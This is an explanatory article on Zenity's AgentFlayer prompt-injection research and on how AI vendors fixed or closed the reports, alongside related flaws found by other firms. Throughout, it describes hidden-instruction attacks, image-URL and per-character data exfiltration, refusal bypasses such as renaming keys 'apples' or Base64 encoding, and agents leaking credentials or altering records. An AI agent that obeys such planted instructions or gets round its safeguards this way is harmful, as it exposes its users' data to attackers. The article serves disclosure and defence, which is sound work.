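# How AI vendors responded to the AgentFlayer vulnerability reports

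## What Zenity reported, and how vulnerability disclosure works

AgentFlayer is the security firm Zenity's name for a set of attacks on AI assistants and agents. Two of its staff, Michael Bargury and Tamir Ishay Sharbat, presented them in August 2025 at Black Hat, an annual security conference in Las Vegas. Agents can act as well as answer questions, using connected tools to search files, send email or edit records. The attackers put instructions in material that these systems read in their ordinary work, such as a document or a support ticket, and the systems carried them out. Zenity had reported the flaws to the vendors before the presentation. OpenAI and Microsoft fixed some of them and paid for the reports, but vendors closed the tickets for other reports.

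### Zenity and its researchers

Bargury and Ben Kliger, both formerly of Microsoft, founded Zenity in about 2021. Kliger is its chief executive and Bargury its chief technology officer. Sharbat is a threat researcher at the firm. He is also a core member of the AI agents group at OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, according to his speaker biography there. In 2024, a year before AgentFlayer, Bargury gave a Black Hat talk, *Living off Microsoft Copilot*. According to SecurityWeek, Zenity showed at the time that an outsider could hijack Microsoft's assistant with a crafted email, Teams message or calendar invite.

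Zenity sells software that watches AI agents and blocks actions they should not take, so it has a commercial interest in how dangerous those agents look. It is open about this interest. Its press release for the talk (Zenity, 2025) promotes its platform, and its web page summarising the findings, *AgentFlayer*, ends by offering a sales demonstration. In a job advert, Zenity credits its attack research with positioning the company "as a security thought leader". The same advert lists Microsoft's venture fund, M12, as an investor, which ties Zenity to one of the vendors it reports on.

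In December 2026, F5, an American maker of networking and security software, agreed to buy Zenity. *F5 to buy AI agent security firm Zenity for about $700 million* (Otto, 2026) and *F5 to acquire Israeli cybersecurity co Zenity for $900m* (Globes, 2026) report different prices. The Globes figure consists of $750 million in cash and $150 million in stock.

*Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) expresses an instinctive suspicion of security researchers' reports, because so many are overhyped, but still calls Zenity's "sobering reading". Both reactions seem about right. The technical write-ups describe each attack closely enough for a vendor to try it, but the marketing is looser. Kliger said in the press release that attackers "are already exploiting these systems in production", but the release names no such attack, and the demonstrations in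 the write-ups ran on the researchers' own test set-ups.

### Indirect prompt injection

All of the attacks rely on indirect prompt injection, in which an AI system reads instructions hidden in content and follows them as if its user had given them. This can happen because a language model receives the user's request and the document's text as a single sequence and cannot reliably tell which instructions it should follow.

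In an invented example, a letting agency has an assistant that can read the office inbox, open tenants' files and send email. An attacker writes to the agency's public address to ask about a flat. Below the signature, in white text on a white background, the attacker includes an instruction to look up the tenants' bank details and email them to an outside address. Later, an employee asks the assistant to summarise the morning's mail. The assistant reads the enquiry, including the hidden text, then opens the tenants' files and sends out the bank details. It can open the files because the employee can, so the attacker gets the use of the employee's access without stealing a password. The attacker could instead have the assistant change the account number on the next rent reminder, which would cause harm without leaking data.

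An exfiltration channel is any route by which stolen data leaves a system. Email is one, and a less obvious one is an image. In Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* post on ChatGPT, Sharbat explained that when the assistant's answer includes an image from the web, the user's browser immediately fetches it from the given address. An attacker who owns the storage at that address can use the hidden text to instruct the assistant to add the stolen data to the end of the address. When the browser fetches the image, the data appears in the attacker's request log, and the user sees a picture.

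### The reports

Zenity published the research in parts over the summer of 2025, some of it before the talk. The archive of Zenity Labs, the firm's research arm, shows who wrote the August research and when it was published. The two Copilot Studio reports are older. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, republished them as *A Copilot Studio Story* (Sharbat, 2025) and *A Copilot Studio Story 2* (Sharbat, 2025), and Zenity's website now publishes both under the AgentFlayer name.

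| Product | Lead author | Published in 2025 | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot Studio | Sharbat | By 26 June | Getting an agent to reveal its data sources and tools |
| Copilot Studio | Sharbat | 7 July | Getting the same agent to send out customer records |
| Cursor | Marina Simakov | 1 August | Taking secret keys from a developer's machine |
| ChatGPT Connectors | Sharbat | 6 August | Taking keys from a user's Google Drive |
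| ChatGPT | Dmitry Lozovoy | 8 August | Further attacks on ChatGPT |
| Salesforce Einstein | Sharbat | 14 August | Corrupting customers' contact details |
| Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot | Bargury and Sharbat | August, in the talk | Turning the assistant against its user |

Copilot Studio is Microsoft's tool for building agents without writing code. In October 2024 Microsoft released a video of a customer-service agent that the consulting firm McKinsey had built with it, and Sharbat made a simplified copy to attack. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* post on the first stage describes how the copy watched an inbox and started work whenever an email arrived, regardless of who sent it. His first emails got the agent to list what it could reach. He then used that list to write emails that got it to send back the contents.

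Cursor is a code editor with a built-in AI agent. Developers often connect it to Jira, a system for tracking tasks and bugs, through MCP (Model Context Protocol), a standard way of linking an agent to outside tools and data. Many companies also copy customers' support requests into Jira automatically. In Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* post on Jira tickets, Simakov showed that this combination lets a stranger write text that a developer's agent will read. ChatGPT has equivalent links, called connectors, to Google Drive, GitHub and similar services. Sharbat used an uploaded document to make ChatGPT search a connected Drive.

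Einstein is the assistant inside Salesforce's customer database. Zenity Labs' *Prompt Mines* reports that attackers got in through support cases, which anyone can create if a company's web form is open to the public. They attacked Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending an email or a calendar invite, and the assistant then gave its user a phishing link or the wrong bank details for a supplier.

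*Pwn the Enterprise* (2025), Bargury's own digest of the talk, reports that the team found more than 3,500 Copilot Studio agents on the open internet, hundreds of mailboxes that open Jira tickets automatically, and hundreds of public Salesforce forms. These are possible ways in, and nobody attacked the companies behind them to see how many would have worked. Each attack also requires the target's agent to have the right tools. The Salesforce attack, for example, fails unless the customer has given Einstein permission to change records.

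### What "zero-click" means

Zenity described most of these attacks as zero-click, or "0click". In security, the term usually suggests an attack that succeeds without the victim doing anything, such as a message that compromises a phone on arrival. The press release encouraged that reading by describing attacks that work "without requiring any user action", and press coverage such as Ynetnews' *In first, Israeli cybersecurity firm exposes ChatGPT vulnerability* repeated it.

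Bargury's working definition is different. In *Pwn the Enterprise* a one-click attack needs the user to take "one ill-advised action", such as clicking a link, and in a zero-click attack the user has nothing tangible to do in self-defence. So the test is whether the victim made a mistake. Whether the victim did anything is a separate matter, and in several of the demonstrations the victim did:

- With ChatGPT Connectors, the user uploaded the poisoned file and asked for a summary.
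- With Cursor, the developer asked the agent for help with the ticket. The agent also had to be in auto-run mode, in which it acts without seeking approval for each step.
- With Einstein, the employee asked for a list of open cases and then asked a follow-up question about the first one.

Only the Copilot Studio attack fits the stricter sense of zero-click. The agent worked unattended, so an incoming email was enough to start the attack, and the reply with the data went out with no person involved. The press release introduced AgentFlayer as a set of zero-click attacks and included Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot, but Bargury's digest classes the attacks on those two products as one-click, since the user has to act on the bad advice.

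Other descriptions from the time were more careful. Black Hat's conference abstract, *AI Enterprise Compromise* (2025), said that some of the attacks needed "one bad click". The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* said they needed "little or no user interaction", and Zenity's summary page limited its claim that no user action was needed to "several scenarios".

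The label isn't dishonest, because assistants are meant to summarise files and it would be odd to blame a user for asking. But whether an attack needs a user to act matters for judging risk. An attacker can email an unattended agent at any hour, read the reply and try again with better wording. If the attack depends on somebody uploading a file or opening a list of cases, the attacker has to wait and may never learn why nothing happened.

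### How coordinated disclosure works

Under coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports a flaw to the vendor privately and allows time for a fix before publishing, because publishing immediately would help attackers as well as warn users. Sharbat's Copilot Studio work went through all the usual steps, and Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* post on data exfiltration includes a timeline of them (the dates are Zenity's).

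Zenity sent its report to the Microsoft Security Response Center, which handles such reports, on 21 February 2025. Microsoft acknowledged it a week later and assigned a case number. An acknowledgement means that someone has logged the report, and it commits the vendor to very little. Reproduction, in which the vendor's engineers make the attack work themselves, matters more, and Microsoft confirmed the behaviour on 13 March. Reproduction can be difficult with language models because the same text may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

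The vendor also rates the flaw's severity, which affects how soon engineers work on it and usually how large a reward the vendor pays. Microsoft rated this flaw critical. It issued a fix and closed the case on 24 April, 62 days after the report. The next day Zenity did a retest, running its attack again to check that it now failed. On 28 April Microsoft awarded a bug bounty, a payment that some vendors make for a flaw they accept. Sharbat's two articles followed in June and July.

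Other security firms follow a similar process. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*, Zvika Babo of Radware reported a different ChatGPT flaw in September 2025 through Bugcrowd, a platform that runs bug bounty programmes for vendors. OpenAI fixed the flaw in mid-December, and Babo published the findings on 8 January.

By custom, the researcher waits about 90 days before publishing. After that, the researcher may publish even if the flaw isn't fixed, since otherwise a vendor could keep it secret forever by not fixing it. Bargury notes in the digest that more than 90 days had passed since the reports to Salesforce and Google. Simakov published her article on Cursor only 35 days after her report, but Cursor had replied within three days, and there is little reason to keep waiting once a vendor has answered.

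When a vendor fixes software that customers install, it releases a new version, often with a CVE (a public identifier for the specific flaw), and customers can check whether they have the update. ChatGPT, Copilot Studio and Einstein run on their vendors' computers, so a fix reaches every customer at once and nobody stays exposed for lack of an update. But customers have nothing to install and may have nothing to inspect. Microsoft did not tell even Zenity, which had reported the Copilot Studio flaw, what the fix consisted of, so Zenity had to guess from tests. A vendor could also weaken such a fix later without anyone outside noticing, unless somebody happened to run the old attack again.

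Bargury's digest explains "fixed" as "injection we used no longer works". This refers to one piece of text, so a differently worded attack might still work. "Ticket closed" means only that the vendor's security team has stopped handling the report. The flaw may be gone, engineers may have it on a list, or the vendor may have decided to leave it. Only "won't fix" records a decision. It means the vendor understands the behaviour and does not intend to change it, perhaps because it regards the behaviour as intended or the risk as the customer's to manage.

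Zenity itself did not keep these terms distinct. It wrote in its press release that "multiple vendors declined to address the vulnerabilities, citing them as intended functionality", which amounts to "won't fix". Bargury's digest from the same week lists Cursor, Salesforce and Gemini as "ticket closed", but it also reprints a reply in which Salesforce promises a fix without giving a date.

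## OpenAI and Microsoft: reports that were fixed and paid for

Bargury's digest lists the attacks on ChatGPT and Copilot Studio as fixed. OpenAI paid Zenity $1,111 for the ChatGPT report, and Microsoft paid $8,000 for the Copilot Studio report. OpenAI seems to have restricted the route by which data left ChatGPT, while Microsoft, as far as Zenity could tell, mainly filtered out the text of the attack.

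### Keys from a connected Google Drive

Sharbat's ChatGPT attack targeted API keys, the long passwords that programs use to log in to one another's services. In a document, he hid instructions in white, one-pixel type for ChatGPT to drop the summary the user had asked for, search the connected Google Drive for keys, and put them into an image address. He explained in the Zenity Labs post on connectors that he framed the request as a story about a developer with a deadline because ChatGPT tends to refuse requests for sensitive information. Bargury wrote in *Pwn the Enterprise* that the attacker needs only the target's email address. That is enough to send the target a file, but the target still has to upload it.

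Before displaying an image, ChatGPT sent the image's address to an OpenAI service called url_safe, which checked whether the image was safe to load. Sharbat's first version failed because the service rejected his address, which belonged to a testing tool for developers. He then moved the image to Azure Blob, Microsoft's cloud storage, and ChatGPT loaded it from an address that contained the victim's keys.

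OpenAI had not published its rules, but the result is consistent with a check that approved addresses by domain, the part of an address that identifies the site. Azure Blob's domain belongs to Microsoft, and many legitimate businesses store files there. But anyone can rent space there and log requests, and the attacker's image passed the check because Microsoft's domain was trusted.

The stolen data had to fit inside a web address, which limited how much could leave at once. A few keys would fit easily, though a long document would not, and a single key may give access to an entire database.

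Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, had already told OpenAI about the Azure gap in October 2024. In his 2025 post *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection*, he used the gap to steal a user's chat history. He wrote that he had asked OpenAI about a fix several times in the month before publishing but received no update.

Neither Sharbat's post nor Bargury's digest gives the date of Zenity's report to OpenAI or of the fix. Bargury listed the flaw as fixed in the week of the talk. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Rehberger writes that OpenAI tightened url_safe around August 2025, which stopped his own attacks. Zenity's attack used the same Azure route, so that change probably stopped it too. If so, OpenAI closed the gap about ten months after Rehberger reported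 it.

### The leak route before and after the fix

Rehberger first reported the image route to OpenAI in April 2023, and he told Microsoft that Bing Chat had the same flaw. Microsoft fixed Bing Chat that May with a setting that limits which sites the browser can load images from. OpenAI introduced url_safe in December 2023, at first only in the web version of ChatGPT, so the iPhone app remained vulnerable.

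Even on the web, the check let small leaks through. Rehberger tested it for Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* by giving each letter and digit its own image address on his site, and nine of the 36 images loaded. That was enough to send out "hi" as two separate requests. He could not work out why the check allowed the image for "a" but blocked the one for "d". A year later the security company Tenable found a larger gap, described in its *TRA-2025-06*. The check allowed bing.com addresses, and Bing's search results use bing.com links that forward the browser to the listed site, so an attacker only needed a site that Bing had indexed.

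All of this concerned images that the user's browser loads. ChatGPT can also open web pages from OpenAI's servers, and the security firm Radware found no comparable restriction there. Radware's *ShadowLeak* (2025) describes an attack on Deep Research, a mode in which ChatGPT spends up to half an hour reading sources and then writes a report. Zvika Babo and Gabi Nakibly put hidden instructions in an email. When the user asked for research on the day's mail, the agent took an employee's name and home address from another message and opened the attacker's web address with those details attached. The request never passed through the employer's network, so the employer could not have detected it by monitoring that network.

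The researchers needed many attempts to make the attack work reliably. The agent refused a plain request to send the data out. Later versions of the request got it to open the address, but it sometimes left off the personal details. The attack worked every time once the instructions told the agent to convert the details into Base64 first, supposedly for security. Base64 is a standard, easily reversed way of rewriting data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Radware believes that the software handling the request then received only a harmless-looking string. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August 2025 without telling Radware, and acknowledged it on 3 September.

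OpenAI also stopped ChatGPT from altering web addresses, so it could only open a link exactly as written. Babo got round this within weeks, using an attack he later published as Radware's *ZombieAgent* (2026). His email listed an address for each letter and digit, and ChatGPT spelled out the stolen data by opening them in turn. To leak "key7", it would open the addresses for k, e, y and 7. To preserve the order, Babo made a separate set of addresses for each position, so a block of ten characters needs 36 × 10 = 360 addresses.

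Babo also made the attack persistent. OpenAI had prevented ChatGPT from using its memory, where it keeps notes about the user, after using connectors in the same chat, but not from using connectors after memory. Babo used a shared file to plant a rule in the memory, and from then on ChatGPT read the attacker's email and carried out its instructions before answering each message. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December 2025.

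### OpenAI's check against a web index

In *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (January 2026), OpenAI described a different check, under which ChatGPT now loads an address automatically only if that exact address is already in an index of the public web. A crawler builds the index as a search engine would, without access to anyone's conversations. Sharbat's Azure address would fail the check, because no crawler could have come across it with the victim's keys at the end. If an address isn't in the index, ChatGPT either tries another site or warns the user.

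OpenAI gave two reasons for not simply keeping a list of trusted sites. Many reputable sites forward visitors elsewhere, as Tenable had shown with Bing, and a strict list would produce so many warnings that people would learn to click through them.

An attacker can still leak some data by using one indexed page per character, as Rehberger pointed out and OpenAI acknowledges in its technical paper. This takes 36 pages, one for each letter and digit, and anyone with a moderately large blog probably has that many indexed already. Each visit reveals one character, so a 40-character key takes 40 visits. With 1,296 pages, one for every pair of characters, it takes 20.

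Rehberger suggested barring ChatGPT from opening the same address twice in a session. An attacker could still avoid repeat visits by using Babo's trick of a separate set of pages for each position in the key, but a 40-character key would need 1,440 indexed pages. That seems a worthwhile obstacle, though not a prohibitive one for someone who can generate web pages with a script.

The check also does not prevent the injection. OpenAI promised only to stop ChatGPT from quietly leaking a user's data through the URL, and said that a page might still contain harmful instructions.

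Rehberger also worried that some OpenAI developers might not know about the safeguard and would leave it out of new products. Something like this happened with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. According to Rapid7's *CVE-2026-14898*, the Codex desktop app for macOS automatically loaded remote images from the model's answers, so hidden instructions could send out keys and source code by much the same route that Rehberger had reported in 2023. Rapid7 knew of no real attack that used this flaw. Data can also leak by routes that don't involve web addresses. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* describes a leak from the isolated environment in which ChatGPT runs code. The model operated as if no data could leave that environment, so the user saw no warning.

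OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* announced the company's most thorough response, an optional setting that switches off features an attacker could use to get data out. According to the programmer Simon Willison (2026), it began reaching personal accounts, including free ones, in June 2026. The setting disables Deep Research, agent mode, images from the web and all live browsing, so ChatGPT can read only stored copies of pages (OpenAI, *Lockdown Mode*). Ordinary software enforces these limits, so a malicious prompt cannot override them. OpenAI does not guarantee that nothing will leak, since connected apps may remain available, and the setting has no effect on network access in Codex.

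### AgentForger and ChatGPhish

Two reports to OpenAI in the spring of 2026 had very different outcomes. Zenity found a flaw, which it named AgentForger, in Workspace Agents, a ChatGPT feature that lets a company's employees build their own agents. A link could include instructions for the agent-building tool in a URL parameter, a value in the web address that the site reads when the page opens. The tool acted on those instructions as if the employee had typed them.

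Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026) describes how, after a single click, the tool built a new agent, connected it to the email, storage and chat services the employee had already authorised, turned off the approval prompts and set the agent to run on a schedule. Kevin Townsend reported in SecurityWeek that the agent followed instructions in emails whose subject line began with "TASK" and mailed the results back to the attacker.

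According to The Decoder's *One tampered ChatGPT link could spawn a rogue AI agent*, Zenity regards AgentForger as an evolution of cross-site request forgery, an old web flaw in which a click makes the victim's browser send a request the victim never intended. OpenAI used a conventional fix, removing the parameter, so rewording the link cannot make the attack work again. Tenable had reported a similar flaw in April 2025, in which a link could submit a prompt to ChatGPT. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* records that OpenAI's fix included a check on whether the request had come from another website.

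The security firm Permiso had more difficulty with its report, ChatGPhish. It found that when ChatGPT summarises a web page, links and images from that page can appear live in the answer. An attacker who controls some of the page's text can use this to place a phishing link, a fake security alert or a QR code inside ChatGPT's interface. The Hacker News reported that the browser also fetches the attacker's images automatically, which reveals the user's IP address and browser details. This leak is much smaller than Sharbat's, and OpenAI's January promise does not cover it, because a browser sends those details with any request, whatever the address contains.

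Permiso reported the problem on 29 April. According to Expert Insights' *ChatGPT Can Be Tricked Into Delivering Phishing Links From Any Web Page*, OpenAI first marked the report "Not Reproducible", then marked a revised version "Not Applicable", and finally called it a duplicate. These answers are hard to reconcile, since a "duplicate" is normally a flaw that someone else has already reported. Permiso published on 29 May, and eWeek's *'ChatGPhish' Attack Turns ChatGPT Summaries Into Phishing Lures* reported no sign of a fix at that point.

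| Flaw in ChatGPT | Reported | Fixed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link that submits a prompt (Tenable) | 15 April 2025 | 30 April 2025 | 15 days |
| ShadowLeak (Radware) | 18 June 2025 | Early August 2025 | About 7 weeks |
| ZombieAgent (Radware) | 26 September 2025 | 16 December 2025 | 81 days |
| ChatGPhish (Permiso) | 29 April 2026 | No fix apparent by 29 May 2026 | Unknown |
| AgentForger (Zenity) | 4 June 2026 | 8 June 2026 | 4 days |

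OpenAI dealt fastest with the two flaws in how its website handled links, where engineers could find the faulty code and change it. ChatGPhish has no such obvious fault to fix, because people want summaries with working links. But severity may explain as much of the difference. AgentForger gave an attacker lasting access to an employee's accounts, while ChatGPhish still needed the user to fall for a bad link. Five cases are too few to separate the two explanations.

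### Copilot Studio

McKinsey used Copilot Studio to build a customer-service agent that read incoming emails, looked up missing details about the customer and forwarded each request to the right person. It drew on several customer databases. Sharbat connected his simplified copy to Salesforce instead, so his attack exposed none of McKinsey's data.

Sharbat's first emails had already made the agent reveal the name of a file listing which employee looked after which customer. In the Zenity Labs post on data exfiltration, he described two more emails. One asked for the contents of that file by name, and within seconds the agent sent back all ten or so rows. He estimated that it could send at most about 100 rows per email. The other told the agent to use its Salesforce tool to fetch customer records and email them to him. He described this as taking the company's entire customer database, but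 each reply held only dozens of records, as many as would fit in one email. Copying a large database would take many emails, but an attacker could keep sending them because no employee was watching the exchange.

Microsoft classed the flaw as information disclosure and issued a fix 62 days after the report. In its public statement on the research, Microsoft said the attack no longer worked because of "ongoing systemic improvements". Sharbat, however, concluded from his retests that Microsoft had mainly added a classifier, a program that tries to recognise malicious instructions and block them before they reach the agent, and that the classifier now recognised his text. He compared this to adding one more sample to an antivirus program's list. An attacker could rephrase the instructions, translate them or hide them in text about a harmless subject to avoid detection.

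Both accounts could be partly true. A classifier that protects every Copilot Studio agent is, in a sense, a system-wide improvement, and outside tests can show that a particular text fails without showing everything else that has changed. Sharbat wrote that prompt injection was "still possible", but he did not publish a reworded attack that got past the fix, which would have largely settled the matter. Microsoft could also have settled it by describing what it had changed. Based on what the two companies have published, Sharbat's explanation is more convincing because it at least rests on tests.

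If he is right, Microsoft's fix was weaker than OpenAI's tightening of url_safe. An address check looks at where data is being sent, so it can stop a leak however the attacker words the instructions, whereas a filter has to recognise each new wording. Microsoft had less room to restrict where data goes, because sending email is part of a customer-service agent's job. Its customers can protect themselves more reliably by specifying exactly which addresses may trigger the agent, as Sharbat advised. This blocks emails from strangers, but also from their own new customers.

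### Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft handled Zenity's findings on Microsoft 365 Copilot, its assistant for Outlook, Teams and Office, differently. Bargury wrote in August 2025 that the attacks he had shown a year earlier still worked. In the phishing demonstration, the user only had to ask Copilot for a summary of their messages, without opening the attacker's email. Bargury listed the ticket as closed, more than 90 days after the report, and mentioned no fix or payment.

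Little seems to have changed since. The Hacker News noted that in March 2026 Permiso again used an email to influence a summary Microsoft Copilot gave its user. trackr.live's *The Model Writes the URL That Leaks Your Data* lists three Copilot flaws of another kind that have CVE numbers: EchoLeak from 2025, and Reprompt and SearchLeak from 2026. In each of them, Copilot's data left through a web request.

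That may be why the phishing report got a worse response. An assistant can give its user a bad link or the wrong bank details without sending any data out, so Microsoft can't stop the attack by blocking a route for data to leave. It would have to stop Copilot from treating the contents of an email as true, or treat the bad advice as the user's responsibility. Bargury's digest includes replies from Cursor and Salesforce but none from Microsoft, so it doesn't explain why the ticket was closed.

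## Salesforce, Cursor and Google: closed tickets and conflicting accounts

SecurityWeek's *Major Enterprise AI Assistants Can Be Abused for Data Theft, Manipulation* reported, citing Zenity, that the ChatGPT and Copilot Studio flaws had been patched and that vendors had marked the rest "won't fix". Cursor's response was consistent with that account. It said the problem was known and told users how to protect themselves. Salesforce and Google, however, told SecurityWeek that they had fixed the flaws.

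### How the attack got past Einstein's design

Most agents call a tool, read the results and then decide what to do next. Indirect prompt injection normally happens when the model reads results that contain an attacker's text. Salesforce built Einstein without that reading step. When an employee asks for open cases, the model chooses a tool to search the database, and ordinary software displays the results without the model reading them. In Zenity Labs' *Prompt Mines*, Sharbat called this a deliberate sacrifice of usability for security. In July 2025, on the blog that carries *Pwn the Enterprise*, Bargury used Einstein as an example of a hard boundary, his term for a limit that ordinary software enforces. He wrote that nobody could inject instructions through its search results "until someone finds a bypass", which his own team had already done.

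The search results stayed in the conversation. Einstein can answer follow-up questions about a list it has just shown, so the model must still have access to that list. Instructions in a support case therefore did nothing when the case first came up, but took effect one question later. Sharbat first planted a false name for the user as a harmless test, and Einstein gave that name when he asked. He then got it to recite an invented list of customer accounts instead of looking up the real one. Zenity calls these delayed instructions "prompt mines", and they could still work five turns after Einstein had retrieved them.

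Salesforce caps each case's subject line, the only free text in the search results, at 255 characters, so Sharbat split his instructions across four cases, which the model read together. Einstein displayed only the first three records it found but kept the others in the conversation, so an employee might never see the planted text. Sharbat set the instructions to take effect when someone asked what the first case was about, a natural question after seeing a list.

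So far, the attacker could only make Einstein give false answers. Einstein did not come with a tool that could change the database. Sharbat assumed that a company had added Update Customer Contact, a ready-made action that an administrator can switch on in two clicks. Einstein then used it to replace every contact's email address. According to The Decoder, the new addresses in the version shown on stage belonged to the attacker's domain and contained the old ones in coded form. The attacker could therefore see who each message was meant for and read it before passing it on.

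### Whether Salesforce fixed it

In a private reply that Bargury reprinted in *Pwn the Enterprise*, Salesforce said its engineers already knew about the finding and were "working to fix it". Salesforce would not give a timeline and closed the case. Bargury published his digest on 8 August 2025, more than 90 days after the report, so Zenity must have sent the report by about 10 May.

Salesforce was more definite with the press, telling SecurityWeek that it had "fixed the specific issue on July 11, 2025", had tested the fix, and that nobody could exploit the flaw any longer. But Sharbat wrote in an article published on 14 August that "as of today, the attack still works." Thomas Morgan, in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents and Agentforce to Hijacking Attacks?*, quoted a vaguer Salesforce statement about "layered, preventive controls", which gave no date and did not claim that the attack had stopped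 working.

On 14 August, the day Sharbat's article came out, Salesforce announced in its *Security Advisories* that Update Customer Contact, the action he had hijacked, would need a person's confirmation before it ran. On 25 August it announced the same requirement for eight more actions, including ones that cancel orders and reset passwords, and said it was extending the requirement to all its standard actions. Salesforce called the change proactive and did not mention Zenity. Any connection is an inference, but the choice of action and the date strongly support it.

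Several guesses could reconcile the two accounts. Salesforce may have blocked only Sharbat's text in July, as Microsoft apparently did with Copilot Studio, so that other wordings still worked. That would fit the phrase "specific issue". Sharbat gave no date for his last attempt, so he may have written his sentence before 11 July and not repeated the test before publishing. Or the July fix may not have reached every customer's configuration.

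The first explanation seems most likely. If the July fix had solved the underlying problem, Salesforce would have had less reason to add a human check to the same action five weeks later. Still, companies sometimes add a second safeguard to flaws they have already fixed, and a dated retest from Zenity would have been better evidence than one sentence. In a blog post about a later Salesforce flaw, Zenity (2025) described the Einstein attack again without mentioning a fix or correcting Sharbat's account.

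The confirmation step looks like a real improvement, whatever prompted it, because it does not depend on a model recognising the attack. An employee who asks what a case is about and is then asked to confirm a change to a customer's email address has a fair chance of noticing that something is wrong. But the change covered only Salesforce's standard actions, and customers who had built their own actions had to add confirmation themselves.

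### ForcedLeak

On 28 July, 17 days after the date Salesforce gave for its Einstein fix, the security firm Noma reported a related flaw in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building agents. Noma named it ForcedLeak and scored its severity at 9.4 out of 10. The attack used a public web form for sales enquiries, which Salesforce stores as "leads". The form's description field accepts 42,000 characters, so Noma did not have the trouble with length that Sharbat had. When an employee asked the agent about the enquiry, the agent also gathered other leads' email addresses and put them into an image URL, the same exfiltration channel Sharbat had used against ChatGPT.

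Salesforce already restricted which domains could supply images, but one domain on its approved list had expired. According to The Hacker News (2025), anyone could buy it for as little as $5. The buyer could then receive the stolen data without violating the restriction.

According to the timeline in *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection* (Paganini, 2025), Salesforce replied on 31 July with the same sentence about not providing timelines that it had sent Zenity. This was evidently a stock reply, so it is weak evidence of how hard anyone was working on either problem. Salesforce did then fix ForcedLeak: it recovered the domain and, on 8 September, six weeks after the report, began enforcing a list of trusted web addresses for Agentforce and Einstein.

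Salesforce described this control as protection "after a successful prompt injection", so it evidently expected some injections to succeed. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*, it claimed only that the patches stop agents' output from going to untrusted addresses, which is easier to believe than a claim to have fixed prompt injection. The control would not have stopped the Einstein attack, because an agent can change a contact record inside Salesforce without loading an outside address.

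### Cursor and the Jira ticket

In the attack on Cursor, the attacker emailed a company's support address, and a help-desk system such as Zendesk copied the email into Jira as a ticket. When a developer asked Cursor's agent to deal with the ticket, the agent read it through the Jira MCP server and treated the attacker's instructions as part of the task.

In her first ticket, Simakov asked plainly for API keys, and the agent refused on security grounds. She wrote in Zenity Labs' post on Jira tickets that she got round the refusal by asking for "apples", which she defined by the characters that begin a common type of login token. The agent found a token in the project's code repository. It could send the token out in a web request or post it as a comment on the ticket. The comment would reach the attacker if the company's systems copied replies back to whoever had sent the original email.

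She then tried to get the agent to steal dummy Amazon cloud credentials stored elsewhere on the machine. The agent refused several times, but complied when the instructions were encoded and presented as troubleshooting. Cursor's External-File Protection was on, but it only stops the agent from changing files outside the project, not from reading them. The agent found the credentials and prepared a web request containing them. Simakov had turned off auto-run as a precaution, so the agent stopped for approval and the credentials were never sent.

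With auto-run on, the request would have gone out without anyone seeing it. Simakov said auto-run is a common setting because approving every tool call is exhausting.

Zenity reported the flaw on 27 June 2025. Cursor replied on 30 June that the behaviour was "a known issue" and that MCP servers connected to untrusted data "present a serious risk to users". It advised users to review each server before installing it and to use only those that access trusted content. It also recommended .cursorignore, a file that lists what the agent should not open, but promised no change to the product.

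This advice would not have helped much. A trustworthy Jira server can still return text written by a stranger, so reviewing the server would not reveal the problem. To stick to trusted content, any company that copies customers' emails into Jira would have to disconnect it. Cursor recommended .cursorignore for secrets in a repository, but Simakov's second test targeted secrets outside the repository.

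Rebecca Lynch of the chipmaker Nvidia described a similar response from Cursor when she reported separate problems. She said Cursor added some optional safeguards but did not mitigate the problems, according to SC Media's *Sloppy AI defenses take cybersecurity back to the 1990s, researchers say* (2025).

### Who was responsible for the Cursor flaw

Snyk Labs' *What is the "Cursor + Jira MCP 0-Click" vulnerability?* (2025) identified three things the agent must do for the attack to work: read text that an attacker controls, read private data and send data out. Jira supplied only the attacker's text. Cursor's built-in tools could read the private files and make the web request, which weakens a reply that attributed the risk to MCP servers.

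Jira and Zendesk are hard to blame. Support tickets are supposed to contain customers' words, which are harmless until a program treats them as instructions. The connector could label tickets that came from outside the company, which might help, but a model could still follow instructions in a labeled ticket.

Cursor has a stronger argument for holding the user responsible. By October 2025, Cursor's *Agent Security* said that each MCP call needed approval by default, and it advised against letting the agent run everything automatically. A developer who turns off those approvals takes on some of the risk. But the developer may not know that a ticket began as a stranger's email. Cursor also knows how people respond to constant prompts, since two of its staff, Gomes and McPeak, wrote in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that people stop reading carefully after enough of them.

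Cursor probably bears the most responsibility, since it sets the defaults for what its agent can read and where the agent can send data. An employer that connects a public inbox to its developers' tools also bears some, because it is the most likely to know about the connection.

Cursor has since changed both relevant controls, though its changelog does not mention Zenity. Cursor's *Run Modes* describes Auto-review, which became the recommended default on 29 May 2026. Calls on the user's approved list run immediately, and terminal commands run where possible in a sandbox with limited access to files and the network. A classifier based on a small language model checks the remaining calls, including MCP calls and web requests. The classifier would probably have examined Simakov's outgoing request, which auto-run would have let through unchecked.

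This is a soft boundary, Bargury's term for a defence that relies on a model recognising an attack. Cursor acknowledges that the classifier can allow a call that the user would have blocked. On its current security page, Cursor describes the run modes as "best-effort guardrails rather than a hard security boundary". It still states on the same page that every MCP call needs individual approval by default, which is hard to reconcile with a recommended default that lets a classifier approve them.

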